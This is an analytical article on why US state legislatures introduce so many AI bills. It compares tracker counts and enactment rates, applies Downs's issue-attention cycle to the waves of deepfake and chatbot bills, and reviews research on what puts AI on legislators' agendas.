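# Why US states introduce so many AI bills, and who writes them

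## What state AI bills are and how many there are

A state AI bill is a proposed state law that deals with artificial intelligence. Each of the fifty US states has its own legislature, and state law covers much of daily life, including crime, schools, insurance, housing, professional licences, consumer sales and the conduct of state agencies. Where federal law leaves room, each state can write its own rules for a new technology, so rules can differ from state to state.

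State legislators have introduced many AI bills since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a public tracker run by the government-relations firm MultiState, lists fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. For 2026, *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) cites a count of 1,539 bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the association that serves state legislators and their staff. Of these, 280 had become law by late November. Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024 and passed none of them, according to *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States* (Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn).

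The label "AI bill" covers very different measures, each of which adds one to the total. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes California's Senate Bill (SB) 53, which requires the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to publish a framework for handling those models and send the state summaries of certain catastrophic-risk assessments. It also includes Nebraska's LB 77, which bars health insurers' reviewers from denying care based solely on an algorithm, and Oregon's HB 2748, which reserves certain nursing titles for humans. Another law on the list, from Mississippi, concerns a task force to study AI, and one from Connecticut allows the testing of self-driving vehicles.

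### How a bill becomes law, and why most do not

Only a member of the legislature, or in some states a committee, can introduce a bill. The idea often comes from a constituent, a news story, a state agency, a company, a union or a campaign group, sometimes with a draft attached. The member takes the idea or draft to the legislature's drafting office, whose lawyers put it into statutory language and fit it to the existing code.

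Most states call the member who introduces a bill its sponsor. California calls that member the author and keeps "sponsor" for an outside organisation that proposes a bill and works for its passage. The Californian words are the more useful ones here, because they keep two roles apart: the author is a legislator, and the outside sponsor is an organisation. A model bill is something else again, a template that a company, advocacy group or association writes for legislators in several states to adapt. Authors also copy directly from one another with no template involved. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives such borrowing as a reason to review each year's bills from all fifty states. (CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a trade group for technology firms.)

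After a bill is introduced, it goes to one committee or several in turn, and the chair usually decides whether it gets a hearing. Committee members may amend the bill, sometimes heavily. Texas's HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, lost most of its mandates on private companies before it passed. A bill that clears committee must pass the full chamber and then go through the same steps in the other chamber (Nebraska has only one). Both chambers must agree on a single text before the governor can sign or veto it.

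All of this has to happen before the session ends, and many sessions are short. In 2026 the legislature was due to close on 6 March in Utah, 13 March in Florida, 13 April in Maryland and at the end of August in California, according to the calendar in JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota had no regular session in 2026 because they hold them only in odd-numbered years. Many legislatures let members file bills before the opening day, and members do this with AI bills. LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026) found more than 150 already filed in 19 states by 13 January.

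New Mexico is an extreme case because in even-numbered years its session lasts at most 30 days, and legislators may take up only budget and revenue bills, bills the governor requests in a special message, and bills from the previous regular session that the governor vetoed. Members still filed several AI bills in 2026. One, HB 22, would have widened an existing offence to cover sensitive deepfakes, meaning fabricated images of real people. The legislature postponed it indefinitely, and Niparko notes that the record marks it "not printed".

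Whether an unfinished bill survives into the next year depends on the state. Most legislatures work in two-year sessions that open in an odd-numbered year (New Jersey and Virginia open theirs in even ones). In 2026, 44 states were in the second year of such a session. Bills left over from 2025 carried over in 23 of them and died in the other 21, where supporters had to introduce them again, according to MultiState.

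Some legislatures, especially New York's, also use companion bills, which are matching texts that members introduce in both chambers so that the two can work in parallel. MultiState counts each New York pair as two bills introduced but as one law if it passes, which lowers the apparent success rate.

Most state bills fail, whatever their subject. According to MultiState, less than 15% of all state bills become law on average. Introducing a bill takes its author little effort, and it may help them respond to a constituent, claim an issue or open a negotiation even if it doesn't pass that year. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, and it became law. In a count of bills, these appear as two bills, with SB 1047 recorded as a failure.

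AI bills do about as well as the rest. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, working from NCSL's yearly summaries, counted 888 of them between 2019 and 2024. Legislatures approved 142, or 16%, and that figure includes 15 measures that NCSL lists as adopted rather than enacted. The average hides wide differences between states. New York's legislators proposed 128 bills in those six years and approved 3. South Dakota's proposed two and approved both. Something similar happened in 2025, when, across the five commonest topics, New York considered 76 bills and passed few while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter, by the figures in AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing*. (AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, is a free-market think tank.)

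### The yearly totals

Two organisations publish series long enough to show the rise.

| Year | Bills, MultiState | Bills, NCSL |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | under 200 | 132 |
| 2024 | 635 | 470 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | over 1,200 |
| 2026 | 1,561 (to March) | 1,539 (to late November) |

The NCSL figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn. An NCSL policy associate gave the 2025 figure to an Arizona House committee, according to Citizen Portal's summary, *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws*. MultiState's figure for March 2026 comes from a copy of its tracker page that Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved on 20 March.

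The two series agree almost exactly for 2025 but differ widely for 2026. MultiState's saved page from 20 March 2026 lists 1,561 bills in 45 states. On the same day, NCSL's tracker listed a little over 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). NCSL's total in late November was still below MultiState's March total. Using NCSL's number for one year and MultiState's for the next could therefore suggest a boom or slump that did not happen.

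Some of the gap probably comes from bills carried over from 2025. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites estimates that lawmakers had introduced at least 240 new AI bills by 1 February, in addition to the many carried over. A tracker that includes the carried-over bills starts the year with hundreds already counted. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in what each organisation counts as an AI bill.

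### Why one year gives such different answers

MultiState counts broadly because its clients want to hear about anything that might affect them. Its total covers generative AI, facial recognition, self-driving vehicles, study committees, regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let firms try out products under relaxed rules), "right to compute" bills (which protect private use of computing power from state limits), and budget items that attract AI investment or fund teaching about AI. NCSL's yearly summary is also broad, covering AI-related bills in the states, the District of Columbia and US territories, each labeled with one or more topics.

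The Vanderbilt AI Law Lab keeps a database compiled mainly from LegiScan, a service that gathers bill records from the state legislatures. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a Consumer Federation of America analysis, describes the database as including everything on AI that was active in the year.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), an annual report from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a data policy non-profit, focuses on what companies may have to comply with. It therefore leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal statutes, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce investment and public education. It includes bills on government use of AI if they are likely to bind the state's private suppliers.

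The tracker run by the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, is even narrower. It covers only bills that apply to private organisations across sectors, which excludes laws on AI in nursing or on therapy chatbots. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts only bills that become law. Its director reported 159 AI laws for 2025 and listed another 37, on data centres, separately (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

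Here is 2025 under the four rules that yield both a number of bills and a number of laws.

| Source of the count | Bills | Laws | Share | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 12% | end of 2025 |
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | 1,065 | 219 | 21% | 11 August |
| FPF, in Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 | about 9% | October |
| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | 56 | 6 | 11% | July |

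The final MultiState figures come from the firm's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Figures on the firm's other pages differ by one law or bill.

The count drops from about 1,200 bills to 210 and then to 56 because each rule excludes more bills. Vanderbilt's row has fewer bills than MultiState's but 75 more laws, even though its count predates the California governor's signing of that year's large batch of AI bills. Timing can't explain the extra laws, because a later count would only have added more. The most likely explanation is that Vanderbilt's database, which takes in everything, includes large general laws that contain a passage on AI, such as state budgets, which nearly always pass. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found 43 budget laws with AI items among 276 AI-related laws of 2023 to 2025. But MultiState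 also counts some budget items, and it would take a law-by-law comparison of the two lists to tell how much of the gap this explains.

The 21% may also not be final, because some of the other 846 bills were still alive in August. Winters and Weiland write that those bills had stalled, failed a vote, been vetoed or never reached a committee. But California's legislature was still in session, and eight of the company-facing laws on MultiState's list for the year are from California. In states that carry bills over to the next year, a bill that stalled in 2025 could move again in 2026.

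FPF's 20 "laws" include nine bills that were awaiting a governor's decision when the report came out. Only eleven had been signed, or 5% of the 210 bills. FPF's count is far below MultiState's mostly because of deepfake laws, which make up 67 of MultiState's 144. Most of them create or extend penalties for people who make or spread the images, and FPF leaves out such changes to criminal law.

Even one organisation's count depends on the date. On 21 November 2025, MultiState had counted 1,136 bills and 136 laws, with seven states still in session. By the end of the year it had counted 72 more bills and 8 more laws. The firm's November list also includes two Virginia laws signed in 2024, because Virginia's session ran from 2024 to 2025.

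The count also depends on the definition of an AI bill within a single state. CAID (2026), a tracker of Colorado legislation, lists 108 bills there related to AI since 2017, of which 38 have AI as their primary subject. Thirteen of the 38 became law, or about a third, which is very different from the national averages. Law firms use yet another definition. A running series on LexBlog (2026), a legal news site, follows bills that affect private developers and deployers and leaves out those on government use, insurance, education, deepfakes, sexual material and elections, among others.

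An enactment rate means little without knowing which bills were counted as introduced and which as enacted. For 2025, "one AI bill in five becomes law" and "one in ten does" can both be accurate.

These counts cover state-level lawmaking, plus D.C. and the territories in NCSL's case, but not local ordinances, so the available evidence on AI lawmaking below the federal level is mostly about states. Cities and counties act too. Babwah Brennen reports that dozens of cities have paused the building of new data centres and a handful have banned them permanently.

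### The argument over "1,000 bills"

In 2025, opponents of state regulation wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. They warned of a patchwork of laws that no company could follow, and cited the total of more than 1,000 state bills as evidence. In March 2026, David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, complained of fifty states going in fifty directions and cited 1,200 bills. According to Hayden, Sacks described these as bills introduced that year, but the number matches the 2025 total, and MultiState's count for 2026 was already above 1,500.

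Critics of that argument answer that very few of the bills regulate AI companies, and the evidence strongly supports them. Of the 144 laws in MultiState's final count for 2025, 27 contained no mandate, 22 bound only public bodies, and 67 dealt with deepfakes. The remaining 28, or one in 43 of the 1,208 bills, put specific mandates on companies that develop AI or use it in their business.

Of the 26 such laws on the firm's November list, only five apply broadly. One of these, Utah's SB 332, merely extends the life of an existing disclosure law, and another, California's AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The other 21 each concern a particular trade or product. For example, California requires food-delivery platforms to let customers reach a person, and Nevada bars utilities from letting an AI system make the final decision on cutting off service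 in an emergency.

Other counts are similar. Of Hayden's 276 laws from three years, 33 (12%), from 12 states, have rules specific to developers or deployers. Which laws to include is a matter of judgement, and MultiState counts 26 from 13 states in 2025 alone, but none of these counts reaches the hundreds. Winters and Weiland note that Dean Ball, an official in Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy, said only a few dozen of the 1,000-plus bills amounted to substantive regulation. The largest group of bills also has little to do with companies. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (Public Utility Center, University of Florida, 2026), which uses a preliminary dataset, puts 223 bills under the government's own use and oversight of AI, about twice as many as under any other theme.

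Winters and Weiland add that 1,000 AI bills is a small number, about 0.4% of the nearly 250,000 bills of all kinds that legislators introduced in the previous legislative year. But most of those 250,000 bills have nothing to do with regulating an industry, so the percentage is a poor measure of whether one industry faces a lot of regulation. AI's share has also risen, from roughly one bill in 1,900 in 2023 to one in 160 in 2026, based on NCSL's counts and assuming a total of about 250,000 bills each year.

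The industry's complaint is stronger when it focuses on differences between state laws rather than the number of bills. A few dozen laws are enough to create those differences. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, emphasizes that states differ in definitions, obligations and enforcement, which raises the cost of selling one product everywhere. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, likewise argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the trouble for small firms is inconsistency rather than any single rule.

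The chatbot laws of 2025 show how much state AI laws can differ, even on the same subject. California requires companion chatbots, products designed to sustain a personal relationship with the user, to remind minors every three hours to take a break. New York requires a notice to the user and a protocol for users who express thoughts of self-harm. Maine requires only clear disclosure where a reasonable consumer might mistake the bot for a person. New Hampshire makes operators criminally and civilly liable for knowingly directing a bot to encourage a child towards self-harm, drugs or sexual conduct.

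Hayden sees a consensus in laws like these because the same worries recur from state to state. That fairly describes what legislators care about, but a company's lawyer has to comply with the wording of each law. Still, a firm could meet most of these chatbot rules at once by adopting the strictest version of each, so the laws differ without contradicting one another. How much the differences cost is an empirical question, and counting bills doesn't help answer it.

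### What remains of the surge

The rise in AI bills is real, at least up to 2025, even though many of them set up study committees, duplicate other bills or are left over from earlier sessions.

Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn found that 169 of the 888 bills they examined (19%) called for a study or set up a task force, commission or oversight body, though some of these bills did other things as well. Removing a fifth of the 2025 total would still leave more than 950 bills.

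Companion bills inflate every year's total, so they distort the totals much more than the growth between years. Even on the unrealistic assumption that every 2025 bill had a twin and no 2023 bill did, 2025 would have about 600 separate proposals, three times the 2023 figure.

Carry-over can hardly explain the jump to 1,208 either. In 2025 nearly every state with a two-year session began a new one, so almost all of that year's bills were new filings. The calendar did raise the count in another way, because all fifty legislatures met in 2025, including Texas's, whereas MultiState had found AI bills in only 45 states in 2024. Some of the 2025 bills must also have been reintroduced versions of proposals that had died with the old session.

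NCSL's label for bills on the private sector's use of AI excludes most peripheral bills, so it is the best single check on whether they explain the growth. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report 86 bills with this label in 2023 and 589 in 2025, a nearly sevenfold rise. NCSL's total for all AI bills rose about ninefold over the same period, so peripheral bills grew faster, but most of the growth remains without them. The label is still broad, since 589 is almost three times the number FPF counted as likely to affect companies.

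From 2024 to 2025, MultiState's count of laws rose 45%, from 99 to 144, while its count of bills rose 90%. Even so, laws that bind companies are recent. If MultiState and Hayden used the same definition, all but a few of the 33 such laws that Hayden found across three years would date from 2025.

The change from 2025 to 2026 is harder to measure. By NCSL's figures, the number of bills rose by at most about a quarter, and in July NYU's count of laws was slightly behind the previous year's pace. Four legislatures that met in 2025 had no regular session in 2026, which should have lowered the total, but the 23 carry-over states brought unfinished bills into the new year, which may have raised it. A clean comparison would need the number of bills first introduced in 2026, which the headline totals of NCSL and MultiState do not separate out.

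## What puts AI on legislators' agendas

Between 2023 and 2025 the yearly number of AI bills rose at least sixfold. The obvious explanation is public alarm. Political scientists' standard model of public alarm is the issue-attention cycle, which the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Downs used pollution as his example but meant the model to cover most domestic problems. He argued that public concern rises suddenly, stays high for a short time and then fades, usually with the problem still unsolved. Its level does not depend on how bad the problem is.

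### The five stages

The stages almost always come in the same order, though each can last a longer or shorter time:

1. *Pre-problem.* The bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups may already worry about it, but the public doesn't. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this point than later, when people take notice.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* A dramatic series of events makes people aware of the problem. They are also confident that somebody can solve it soon, and they press politicians to say so.
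3. *Realising the cost.* People gradually see that a solution would take a lot of money and real sacrifices, because the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit many of them. Cars cause smog, for example, and millions of people want to drive.
4. *Decline.* Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored. By now another issue has usually reached stage two and draws attention away.
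5. *Post-problem.* The issue drops into the background, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that governments set up during the enthusiasm mostly survive, so the issue still gets more attention than it did before its discovery.

Downs wrote that problems that go through the issue-attention cycle tend to hurt a minority, to come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and to lack the excitement needed to stay in the news. AI harms fit the first two conditions well, because few people appear in fake sexual images, while very many use the kind of software that makes them. The third is doubtful, since AI companies keep releasing things that make news.

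Downs's model describes public attention. Applied to bill counts, it implies that they jump in the first session after an alarming event, fall once legislators learn that the bills would be expensive or provoke lawsuits or industry opposition, and then settle somewhat above their old level. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that Downs left it unclear whether governments act before or after the public realises what a solution would cost. If they act before, a fall in new bills may only mean that the laws are already in place.

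Peters and Hogwood also tested the model, using 2,071 cases of federal bodies being created, replaced or abolished between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. Where their data allowed a comparison, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Government attention seems to come in waves, but it doesn't drop back to its earlier level.

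### One cycle or many?

The totals for AI show no such wave. Both long series, MultiState's and NCSL's, have risen every year since 2023. This doesn't refute Downs, because four years is a short time and he let the stages vary in length. But it makes more sense to look for the cycle in single topics, because "AI" covers several problems. A faked recording of a candidate and a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm alarm people for different reasons, and a state can deal with one while ignoring the other.

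Election deepfakes have the best record. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, kept by a consumer advocacy group, lists state bills on AI-made images, audio or video that show candidates doing or saying things they never did. Sorting its entries by legislative session gives roughly these figures:

| Session | Election-deepfake bills introduced | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 3 |
| 2024 | 86 | 23 |
| 2025 | 64 | 8 |
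| 2026 (to 21 October) | 30 | 6 |

The bill counts are approximate, since some entries lack an introduction date and refiled bills count twice. The figure for 2023 is probably too low, because every bill listed for that year either became law or was still alive in 2024, which suggests that the list omits bills that died in 2023. The jump is still real, since two other sources show it too. Ballotpedia (2024), an online encyclopedia of American politics, counted deepfake bills of every kind and found an average of 28 a year from 2019 to 2023, then 294 by June 2024. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, found a surge in 2024 among 319 bills going back to 2019.

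The number of new bills fell by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2026. The fall looks real too, because the two years are comparable. Both were election years and, in most states, the second year of the session.

This may partly reflect the public losing interest, since some of what happened looks like Downs's third stage, with limits on free speech as the drawback. A federal judge blocked one of California's laws in October 2024, and Public Citizen lists Hawaii's as struck down. Governors vetoed two bills in Louisiana in 2024 and two in Virginia in 2025. *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), from the free-market think tank R Street, also reported little evidence that AI had affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared. Even so, legislators in 25 states were considering new proposals in spring 2025.

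The simpler explanation is that many states had already passed a law. Five states had one on Public Citizen's list when 2024 began. By July 2025 the number was 28, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). The number of states without a law had halved, and nearly all the 2026 bills came from those states. Some of them also had bills left over from 2025, so their members had less reason to file new ones. That accounts for most of the decline, though perhaps not all of it, since bills fell by more than half. The number of bills rose and fell as Downs described, but the passage of laws did at least as much as boredom or cost to reduce it.

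The cycle shows up only when the topic is narrowed this far. Ballotpedia counted 64 deepfake laws by 10 July 2025, up from 52 by the same date in 2024. Of the 64, 42 covered sexual deepfakes and 8 covered political ones. Between January and July, the number of states with a law on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45. By July 2026, only one state had no deepfake law (Ryan 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*). If a wave of bills ends once nearly every state has a law, this one should be near its end too, unless legislators find a new angle.

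Legislators' interest in chatbots is much newer. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) dates it to 2025, when five states passed chatbot laws. In the 2026 sessions, the Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, about half of them on companion chatbots. The report gives no count of chatbot bills introduced in 2025, so the size of the rise is unknown. Before the 2026 sessions opened, MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* predicted that they would focus on chatbots and children's safety.

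Overlapping waves like these would explain why the total keeps rising even though one of its best-documented categories has shrunk. Concern shifted from election deepfakes to sexual ones, and then to chatbots. Downs thought a new issue pushes the old one out of public view. Here the old and new issues both count as AI, so the number of AI bills still goes up.

### From event to bill

If alarming events set off these waves, bills should follow events in time. Three events are good candidates.

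The first is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although legislators had worked on AI before that. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) cites a count of nearly 150 AI bills introduced between 2019 and 2022. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's figures imply about 286 for the same period, or roughly 70 a year, and their count then rises to 132 in 2023 and 470 in 2024. The largest increase would be expected in 2024 rather than 2023, because ChatGPT appeared only weeks before most 2023 sessions opened and few members had time to prepare a bill. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having contributed to the increase, but it can't separate that effect from the effects of other AI developments in those two years.

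The second event took place in New Hampshire in January 2024. Two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a recorded call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. According to the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, 14 states enacted rules on political deepfakes between 1 January and 31 July that year. New Hampshire passed two, in July and August.

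Much of this was already under way before the robocall. Minnesota, Washington and Michigan had passed such laws in 2023, and members in Wisconsin and Ohio had introduced bills that November and December. R Street describes a high degree of concern about AI misinformation ahead of the 2024 election, and legislators know election dates years in advance. The robocall gave supporters a vivid example and probably helped bills through committee, but it doesn't seem to have started the wave. Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift also spread widely online that January, so even the later deepfake bills had more than one possible trigger.

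The link between event and bill is clearer for the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In January 2025 a California senator introduced SB 243, the companion-chatbot bill. That August, while the bill was pending, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over their son's death, and their lawsuit may have helped the bill pass. The governor signed it in October.

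Nearly a year passed between the Florida death and the California bill, and for most of that time, until the lawsuit, the public did not know of the case. By early 2026 there were 13 such lawsuits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, most of them brought by parents of minors who had died, attempted suicide or harmed themselves.

The content of the bills is better evidence of the lawsuits' influence than their timing. The lawsuits allege that companies designed chatbots to make users emotionally dependent and left out safeguards such as age checks. Bills in Washington, Oregon, Iowa and Georgia target the same design features. Coincidental timing wouldn't explain that match, though shared advocates might, since child-safety groups drafted some of the chatbot bills. Legislators did not adopt the whole case against the companies. Many bills require a chatbot to refer a distressed user to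 a crisis line, but the Future of Privacy Forum found none that would require it to end a risky conversation.

### Whom legislators follow

Legislators hear about events from constituents, reporters and colleagues in Washington. For *Bottom Up?* (2026), Andreu Casas, Oscar Stuhler, Jonathan Nagler and colleagues tried to find out which of these sources matter. They collected more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, posted by state legislators, members of Congress, presidents, national and regional media, and members of the public in several states. They trained a program to label each tweet by topic, then used time-series models to see which groups' changes of topic state legislators tended to follow.

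*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by New York University's CSMaP of its own study, reports that state legislators followed the priorities of their constituents, above all committed partisans who pay close attention to state politics. They also followed members of Congress. Regional media had a moderate effect, while presidents and national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had no substantial effect.

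The Twitter study covers issues in general, not AI, and what politicians post is only loosely related to the bills they file. If the pattern holds for AI, however, a national scandal reaches a statehouse mainly through voters who bring it up and through discussion in Congress. Congress has discussed AI a great deal but produced hardly any legislation on it. *Top-Down Federalism*, by McCann, Shipan and Volden, examines whether Congress can change state policy simply by drawing attention to an issue, without passing anything. The Twitter study suggests that Congress can at least influence which issues state politicians pay attention to.

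The closest evidence on AI concerns federal politicians. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024) analyzed weekly counts of 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, using models that account for how each series depends on its own past. In a week when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary fluctuation), Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI than its usual 6.7, a rise of 22%. The effect of Congress's tweets on public tweeting was about 2%. In a second model, which combined all three groups and allowed for delays of up to two weeks, the public also led.

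Schiff then split the messages by frame. When the public talked about AI and innovation, Congress's attention to the topic then rose by 20%. The estimate for ethics was 13%, but it wasn't statistically significant, and the estimate for competition with other countries was close to zero. He concludes that the public had no special influence on how much attention Congress paid to the ethics of AI.

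That conclusion is shakier than the first one. Members of Congress posted only 413 tweets about AI ethics in three years, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Schiff notes that people who use the hashtag #AI are not a representative sample of voters, and he warns that Congress and the public may both have been reacting to the same outside events. He also found that ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of what Congress tweeted about AI, while among the public it rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress were getting their worries about AI from somewhere else, perhaps from researchers and campaign groups.

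Since then the general public has caught up. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

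These polls can't explain why the bills began to multiply, because that happened years earlier. They also don't measure how much people care, since someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and never think of it when voting. But legislators can see from them that an AI bill carries little political risk, because few voters anywhere want the technology to go faster.

### What an email can do

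Organisations can write to legislators directly, without waiting for an event. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested how well this works. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of them, with an invitation to a webinar on AI policy.

The researchers randomly assigned each office one of six emails. There were three versions, each framed around either economic and technological competition or ethics and society. One version told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial-recognition match. Another gave expert information, with fact sheets. The third, the control, had only background on the organisation and a link to its website. The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended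 it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control and stories raised it by 34%, but the researchers treat the two as equally effective. Framing made no difference either. Schiff and Schiff report that offices in both parties were as interested in AI's ethical problems as in its economic promise. Offices responded more in well-staffed legislatures than in part-time ones, and more in states that had not yet legislated on AI than in states that had.

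In 2021, a year before ChatGPT and well before most voters had an opinion on AI, it was fairly easy to interest a statehouse in the subject. Getting a bill introduced is much harder. A click takes a second, and an aide may be the one who does it, while a bill needs a member willing to sponsor it and a drafting office to put it into legal language. The percentages are also relative to the control group. If 10 offices in 100 had responded to the plain email, a 34% rise would mean three or four more. Nor does interest always lead to support for regulation, since a member who attends a webinar on the race with China may come away determined to block it. The experiment measured attention and did not track which bills the offices later filed.

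Other researchers have studied lawmaking more directly. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills. He briefed each member on four bills picked at random from a set of 16, then looked at whether the briefings had changed the members' positions. But those bills had already been written. Nobody seems to have approached legislators at random about AI and then counted the bills, an experiment that would settle the matter.

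### Why file a bill that will probably fail

By most counts, fewer than one in five AI bills becomes law. Legislators know this and introduce them anyway, partly because voters reward more than results. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew argued that politicians gain from taking a public position whether or not anything comes of it. A bill is a convenient way to do this because newspapers can report it and the legislator can point to it at the next election. Even if the bill dies in committee, its sponsor has taken a public stand against the chatbot companies, and no one has to live with the consequences of a badly drafted law.

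AI was unusually well suited to this because at first it was not a partisan issue. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties, even for regulation. The survey drew only 129 responses to more than 7,300 invitations, but later sponsorship figures also show interest from both parties. Democrats introduced 53% of the chatbot bills of 2026 and Republicans 46%. Of the deepfake bills before legislatures in 2025, Ballotpedia counted 141 from Democrats, 88 from Republicans and 106 with sponsors from both parties. Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for bipartisan legislation is narrowing as AI gets tied to issues on which the parties already disagree and as lobbying becomes better organised.

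They also describe a tactic they call subsystem shopping. Because AI affects nearly everything, its advocates can attach it to whichever existing field of policy has the easiest politics, such as insurance or education. This may increase the number of bills as much as any scandal does. A member of the health committee can write an AI bill about health, a member of the insurance committee can write another about claims, and each counts separately even if a single broad bill could have covered both. According to IAPP (2026), broad bills covering AI across the economy, already rare, became rarer in 2026, while narrow bills on particular uses multiplied.

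Legislators can also use a failed bill as the first draft of a later one. Idaho's law on election deepfakes began as HB 426 in January 2024, came back as HB 565 in February and passed as HB 664 in March. Public Citizen lists these as three bills, two of which failed. In Maryland, a bill passed both chambers in 2025 but did not become law, and members succeeded with a new one in 2026. With each attempt, the author learns who objects and to which clause, and after a few attempts becomes the person colleagues consult on the subject.

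Legislators can also use a bill to bargain. At least eight bills on the same list ended up inside other bills. Illinois legislators folded four proposals on election deepfakes into one large elections bill in May 2026, and Hawaii's did the same with two in 2024. A tracker may record such bills as dead even though their authors got some or all of what they wanted. Filing a bill also gives agencies and companies that dislike the text a reason to talk to the member who filed it.

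Another reason is that Congress has passed so little on AI that a state legislator can always say somebody has to act. Jacobson and colleagues describe the early state bills as an effort to fill the gap left by federal gridlock. But the gap can't be the whole reason. Congress acted on sexual deepfakes with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove such images when people have not consented to them. MultiState still expected more state bills on the subject in 2026, with targets beyond the people who make the images.

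## Which states introduce and pass AI bills

Legislators file AI bills in every state, but the states that file the most are mostly not the ones that pass the most. By August 2025, New York, Illinois, Texas, California and Maryland had filed the most bills that year, according to Winters and Weiland. The states that had passed the most laws included Texas, Georgia, North Dakota, Montana and Utah. California ranked 12th in laws passed and Illinois 34th.

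### Bills from blue states, laws from red ones

Winters and Weiland also grouped the year's bills by how each state voted in the 2024 presidential election. States that Donald Trump won introduced 42% of the bills and passed 62% of the laws. The averages below are calculated from their totals.

| 2025, to 11 August | 31 states Trump won | 19 states Harris won |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | 448 | 617 |
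| Laws | 136 | 83 |
| Share of bills that became law | 30% | 13% |
| Bills per state | 14 | 32 |
| Laws per state | 4.4 | 4.4 |

States that voted for Donald Trump passed 62% of the AI laws, but they also make up 62% of the states (31 of 50). On average, a state passed the same number of AI laws whichever candidate it chose. States that voted for Kamala Harris had more than twice as many bills per state but did not pass more laws.

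Timing made the Trump states look relatively more active that year. The four states that hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, including Texas, all voted for Trump, and their legislators fit two years of lawmaking into one. The August cut-off also left out California's main batch of AI laws.

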